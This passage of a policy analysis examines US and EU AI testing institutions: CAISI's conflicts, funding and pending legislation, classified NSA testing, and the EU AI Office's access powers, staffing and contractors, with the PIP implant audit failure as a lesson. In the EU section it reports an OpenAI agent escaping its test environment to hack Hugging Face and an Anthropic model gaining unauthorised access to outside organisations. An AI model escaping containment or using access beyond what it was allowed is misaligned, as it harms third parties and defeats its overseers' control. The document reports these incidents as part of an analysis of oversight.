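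CAISSI's current remit gives it a further conflict of interest. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the centre's tasks both leading "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks and representing the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Because the centre has to argue against foreign rules on American AI, it has a reason to hope that its tests find American AI safe.

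In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or bury the results to please the technology industry. Others think that working more closely with the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. They have a point, because CAISI was largely ignored in June, and AISI gained a lot from having Jade Leung as the prime minister's adviser. But Leung held a public post and AISI publishes much of its work, so outsiders can compare its findings with what ministers do. Informal reporting may leave no record of what the testers reported or who changed it.

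### The case for classified testing

Some findings are dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how a model broke into a power company's network would help anyone with access to a similar model do the same, and even a general result can show criminals which model is worth stealing.

The NSA also has specialists whom CAISI would struggle to hire. They know how foreign governments attack networks, and they can compare a model's abilities with hacking methods that no public benchmark includes. Even Ted Budd, a Republican senator who objected to the publication halt, praised the agency's "world-class cybersecurity expertise".

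Keeping a test secret can make it useful for longer. Once questions are public, they can end up in the data that developers use to train new models, and a high score may then reflect memorization instead of skill. A classified benchmark largely avoids this if the government also controls what developers learn when their models are tested.

Classified testers may also find it easier to get officials to listen. In June, CAISI learned that a phone call from an executive can influence officials more than a good evaluation from a small office at NIST. The NSA director is one of the officials who make such decisions, and a cabinet member who ignored a written warning from the director would be taking a personal risk.

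### The case against it

The main objection is that the agencies involved would be checking their own standards, the concern behind Mingyan Liu's proposal to use FFRDCs as assessors. Secrecy makes this worse. If the NSA set the threshold too high, nobody outside would know there had been a decision to question, and if it set the threshold too low, developers couldn't tell why they were losing time.

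The NSA also has mixed interests. The Congressional Research Service explains that the review period would give agencies time to examine models for offensive as well as defensive uses. The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so it may value a model for the same abilities that make it dangerous to release. Storing sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would make those systems a more attractive target for spies.

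In a letter of June 26 to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, Senator Budd objected to the loss of public evidence (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work alongside other agencies and publish "to the extent possible". His criticism is significant because he supported the administration's wider security aims. The later reports on Chinese models gave him part of what he wanted, though it's impossible to tell whether his letter influenced them.

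Britain's experience suggests that a government can publish test results while keeping sensitive details secret. AISI published its Zero Energy results without the attack itself, after a review by the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of Britain's signals intelligence agency. The United States could similarly keep the NSA's questions and methods secret but publish the general meaning of the threshold, the names of the models tested and the results.

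The order also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was bad at breaking into computers would fall below its threshold. CAISI has a wider remit, which includes biological and chemical weapons, though it is the weaker and less well-funded office.

Staffing is also a problem. The Brennan Center notes that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and that the NSA went through a political purge of its leadership in 2025. Classified work also brings clearance delays and excludes non-citizens.

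### How much money the centre gets

CAISI's finances depend on which figure people quote.

| Figure | Amount a year | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | The most that Congress let NIST spend on the centre from its AI funds |
| Actual 2026 funding | About $15 million | The appropriation plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund |
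| House bill | $20 million | Permission to spend in each year from 2027 to 2032 |
| "Limited" centre | $26 million | IFP's estimate for basic evaluations and standards |
| White House request for 2027 | $27 million | $11 million for existing work and $16 million for expansion |
| "Equipped" centre | $84 million | IFP's estimate for everything in the AI Action Plan |
| Withdrawn House amendment | $100 million | What the bill's sponsor thought might be needed |

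The Associated Press put AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer put it at almost six times. Both figures are reasonable, because the Associated Press counted only the appropriation and Transformer included the loan.

The appropriation is also weakly worded. According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million on expanding its work through the centre. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could give the centre less without breaking the instruction.

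The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, based its two estimates on a list of the centre's tasks and the people needed for each. It assumed a technical expert would cost about $350,000, which is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs. At that rate, the whole $10 million appropriation would pay for 28 experts and leave almost nothing for computing. In the $84 million estimate, the four main groups of tasks cost $52 million, nearly half of it for developing evaluations and standards. The rest of the budget covers managers, support staff, overheads, contractors and computing.

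The estimate is probably too low for testing. IFP assumed that many evaluations could run for years before needing major updates, so the centre could hire more people at first to build them and later move those staff to other work. AISI's experience with Zero Energy suggests that tests need replacing sooner, which would require the centre to keep those staff building tests. On the other hand, IFP included tasks that have little to do with testing, such as hackathons, and consulted people at evaluation organisations, who tend to favour spending more on evaluation.

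The House bill's $20 million is lower than the White House's own request, mainly because of a procedural rule that, according to Transformer, stopped committee members from authorising more than a ceiling set by House appropriators. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called the amount "insufficient" and offered the $100 million amendment, then withdrew it. He said nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately each year.

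The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for departments and agencies including Commerce, Justice and NASA. It names AI among the fields the committee supports at NIST. IFP's larger budget would take about 0.1% of the total, so cost doesn't explain why the centre is small.

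### Where the law stands

The House science committee approved Obernolte's bill unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would establish the centre in law, rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and limit how many "critical technical experts" it could hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit but withdrew that amendment too. The bill also orders a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some committee members have discussed moving it to the Energy, Defense or State departments, because Commerce's main job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault in a successful American product.

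Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have drafted a much larger bill called the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million for the centre, take it out of NIST and put it in charge of licensing private auditors of frontier AI. Frontier developers would have to hire an auditor but would not have to follow its advice. Most Democrats objected to the draft because it would override many state AI laws. A separate proposal, the FRONTIER Act, was waiting for a committee vote in August. Suhas Subramanyam, a House Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing AI to it after the Hugging Face incident (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

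As of early December 2026, no reported attempt to put the centre into law had gone further than the committee vote in June. Obernolte's bill and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill will both lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass them first.

A law would make it harder for a future commerce secretary to abolish the centre, and some recruits would find it a safer place to work. But it would protect the centre's freedom to publish only if Congress included that protection. Congress could also leave the law in place and end the funding, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

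## The EU AI Office: legal powers, outside experts and private certifiers

The British and American testing centres see unreleased models only if developers agree, but the European Union's AI Office can order a developer to give it access. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which set it up in 2024 to enforce the AI Act. The Act covers AI on the EU market wherever the developer is based.

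The AI Act relies on two groups of experts. The AI Office oversees the developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. For some high-risk products, such as many medical devices that use AI, the manufacturer hires a private certifier, known as a notified body, to check the product before it goes on sale.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also keep technical documentation, though the Act exempts free and open-source models unless they fall under its stricter rules for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk for any model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report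 serious incidents.

### From documents to fines

These duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The mildest power is a request for documents or information. A developer that ignores the request, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine.

The AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents aren't enough to judge whether its developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

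The European Commission spelled out what access means in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026). Testers can ask for the model's weights, the computers that run it and anything an employee can see. The developer can't impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logs of what the testers do, which helps keep the test questions secret. Under the regulation, the Commission decides how much access testers get, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose how much to give their embedded assessors.

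The Commission can then order a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, so this power depends on having people who can evaluate models. In urgent cases the Commission can act sooner, including by blocking a model's release, on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the law.

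Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package known as the AI Omnibus, which left all these powers in place. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. From December 2, 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

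### What the AI Office has used so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

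Some of the AI Office's information requests concerned two incidents from the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

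Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI's agent escaped during a test. But it requires developers of models with systemic risk to deal with dangers that arise during development. If the exemption takes precedence, the AI Office will have little authority over models that companies use only internally, which may be the most dangerous.

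On September 11, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No public report shows that it has done so yet, or that it has ordered an evaluation or fined a developer. Three or four months is a short time for a regulator that must let companies respond, so this isn't evidence that the AI Office is timid.

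### Staff, contracts and pay

Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That implies at least 21 technical staff in the unit, or about 15% of the office. Other units probably have technical staff too, but Virkkunen gave no total. Britain's AISI has more than 100 technical staff.

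*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, July 2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit had 71 people in total.

The Commission expects to fill about 40 more posts in the two units during 2027, if the budget allows. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications from technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, so only some of the 40 will test models. Contracts start at one year and can't exceed six years in total. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a standard EU recruitment test. The citizenship rule excludes most researchers at the American and British companies that build the leading models.

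The pay is low for the field. Graduate-level contract staff earned basic pay of €4,449 to €8,250 a month in July 2025, according to Fusion for Energy's *Remuneration* (2025), a pay table from another EU body. The European Defence Agency starts people with five to 17 years' experience at the second-lowest of these six grades, according to its own *Remuneration* (2025). That grade paid €5,034 a month, or about €60,400 a year. If the AI Office does the same, an engineer with ten years' experience would start on less than £65,000, the lowest salary AISI advertised in 2025. The difference in take-home pay is smaller, because EU staff can get allowances for children and for living abroad, and they pay an EU tax instead of national income tax.

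At least two AI Office staff moved to Britain's AISI in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The six-year limit will force others out when they know the work best. Like any fixed term, it also gives officials less reason to build expertise and more reason to please the companies that might hire them next.

### Hiring outside evaluators

The Commission has tried to fill the gap with contractors. In 2025 it offered €9 million for outside help with assessing systemic risks, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). Five of the six contracts each cover a type of risk:

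- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- hacking
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- wider effects on society

The sixth contract pays for software to run tests on AI agents. Contractors must also build tests that are private to the Commission.

A group led by FAR.AI, an American nonprofit, won the contract on weapons. According to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), it will work with the AI Office for three years, writing risk scenarios, setting thresholds, attacking models' safeguards and briefing officials on new developments. If all six contracts last that long and are the same size, each would be worth €500,000 a year. That would pay for fewer than two experts at the cost per person that the Institute for Progress assumed for the American centre.

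The Commission must also consider whether the experts it appoints to carry out official evaluations are independent. It has to look at whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and at the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer whose model is being evaluated can object to an expert, and the Commission can dismiss experts who lose their independence.

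These rules will be hard to apply to the best-known evaluators. The Commission has hired METR to help its officials spot signs that models are evading human control, according to The Irish Times (2026). METR also works inside Anthropic and OpenAI by agreement. SecureBio belongs to FAR.AI's group, works with Anthropic and has had a contract with the American testing centre. The regulation requires the Commission to consider such ties but doesn't automatically exclude anyone. The rule would have little effect unless the Commission read it strictly, which would exclude some of the few people who can do the work.

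### The scientific panel and its alerts

The AI Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who began two-year terms in June 2026, according to Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*. The Commission chooses the members, who under the Act's *Article 68* must have expertise in AI, be independent of every AI developer and be able to work carefully and objectively. They may not take instructions from anyone and must publish a declaration of their interests. Separately, Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford University, is the AI Office's lead scientific adviser.

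The panel's strongest tool is a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office. The panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. For example, if published tests showed that a new model gives beginners a lot of help with making a pathogen, the panel could send the AI Office the facts, its reasons for concern and the developer's contact details. After telling the AI Board, the office could demand documents or evaluate the model.

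The office can investigate without an alert and isn't obliged to act on one. The panel can't demand anything from a developer, but it can ask the Commission to request information for it. Alerts will therefore rest mainly on public evidence, at least at first. Their main value may be political, because an office that ignored a written warning from its own scientists would struggle to justify that after an accident.

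### How notified bodies work

The AI Office has no part in certifying most high-risk products. For many uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, companies check their own compliance. Notified bodies mainly assess products that already need an outside certificate and some biometric systems, such as facial recognition.

| | General-purpose models | Products that need a certificate |
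|---|---|---|
| Who judges compliance | The AI Office | A notified body |
| Who chooses the judge | The law | The manufacturer |
| Who pays | The EU budget | The manufacturer |
| When the check happens | Usually after release | Before sale, with later audits |

A certifier that wants to become a notified body applies to an authority in its own country, normally with a certificate of competence from the national accreditation body. The authority examines the certifier's staff, insurance, security and independence from the companies it would assess. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object, or two months if the certifier has no accreditation certificate. After that, the notified body can work for manufacturers from anywhere in the EU.

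The national authority continues to supervise the notified body and can suspend or cancel its status. The Commission can investigate if it doubts a body's competence. Under the AI Act, a notified body examines the manufacturer's quality system and technical documentation and carries out periodic audits. It can get access to the trained model only if other ways of checking have failed.

Manufacturers pay notified bodies and can switch to another one, as the factories in Gujarat could with their auditors before the experiment there. EU medical device rules forbid notified bodies from tying their assessors' pay to the results. That removes the assessors' most direct incentive to be lenient, but the notified body's managers still know which clients might leave.

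### What TÜV Rheinland missed at PIP

The best-known failure of this system involved breast implants. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone implants to several hundred thousand women worldwide. From 1997 it used TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to certify them. PIP was approved to use a medical-grade gel but filled most of its implants with a cheaper one that it made from industrial silicone. Its implants were about twice as likely to rupture as others.

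TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's quality system and the implants' design documents. Its auditors visited the company eight times between November 1998 and January 2008, each time with advance notice. Mas admitted that he had ordered staff to hide the industrial gel from the auditors. TÜV never tested an implant or looked through PIP's business records. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison.

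Purchase records could have exposed the fraud much earlier. As a made-up example, 100,000 implants containing 300 grams of gel each would need 30 tonnes. If PIP had bought only five tonnes of approved gel, an auditor could have worked out that most of the implants contained something else without cutting one open.

Courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland should have looked. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued the company for €40,000. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a product might not comply. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim compensation. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim, though in 2020 it accepted that patients could in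 principle sue a notified body that broke its duties.

French courts were harder on TÜV Rheinland, though not consistently. A court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and France's highest court overturned that decision in 2018. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent. One argument against it was that its auditors should have noticed how little approved gel PIP was buying.

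The EU tightened its medical device rules after the scandal. Notified bodies must now make a surprise visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years, and experts from the Commission and other countries help vet the notified bodies. The AI Act's certification procedure requires periodic audits but not surprise ones. Mas fooled auditors who relied on his company's paperwork, and an AI company's test reports could mislead auditors in the same way. For AI, the equivalent of the gel invoices might be records of computing power, which should match the training runs a developer has declared.

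### Does legal access make up for too few people?

TÜV Rheinland had the right to make surprise visits to PIP but didn't use it. The AI Office may also leave some of its powers unused, in its case for lack of staff.

The European Commission describes technical dialogues with developers as "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. It says that most developers of the most advanced models have signed its code of practice, and that it has built the structures and skills to enforce the rules. It can also call on contractors, the scientific panel and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

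Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the AI Office significantly underresourced and says that even fewer outside evaluators are qualified to test frontier models. It cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units, which would have about 111 with the 40 new posts. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

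A comparison with aviation strengthens the critics' case. The two units now have 71 people for the more than 30 companies that received requests, or about two per company. The FAA office that failed to catch Boeing's mistakes had 45 people for one company. Most of these companies need much less attention than Boeing, but a few probably need more.

ENISA's attempt to get access to Anthropic's Mythos shows how legal power can help regulators obtain a model. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Thirty members of the European Parliament called for access, and the company declined to attend a hearing, citing short notice, before agreeing in principle in June to share the model with ENISA. The Commission said it would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August. ENISA was testing the model in September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing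 Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release.

Nobody has said whether the approaching deadline persuaded Anthropic. If it did, the power was useful before the Commission exercised it, and without much extra staff. But AISI had already published tests of Mythos, relying only on the company's goodwill. Developers cooperate with AISI partly because its testers find flaws the developers want to fix, and the EU can't gain that appeal by passing a law.

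A legal right of access helps most when a company refuses to cooperate, offers a weakened version of its model or wants to choose what evaluators see. It doesn't help officials decide what to ask for, or tell whether a model failed a test because it lacked the skill or because they set the test up badly. METR's study of Anthropic was slow even with experienced people and a willing company. If a company resisted, an evaluation would take longer, and the company's lawyers would examine every step.

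The AI Office also has to consider politics. It belongs to a Commission that wants Europe's own AI industry to grow, and the United States treats European technology rules as a trade issue. Recalling an American model would therefore be a decision for the Commission's leaders as much as for its engineers. A thorough evaluation would make a recall easier to defend and harder for a reluctant commissioner to reject.
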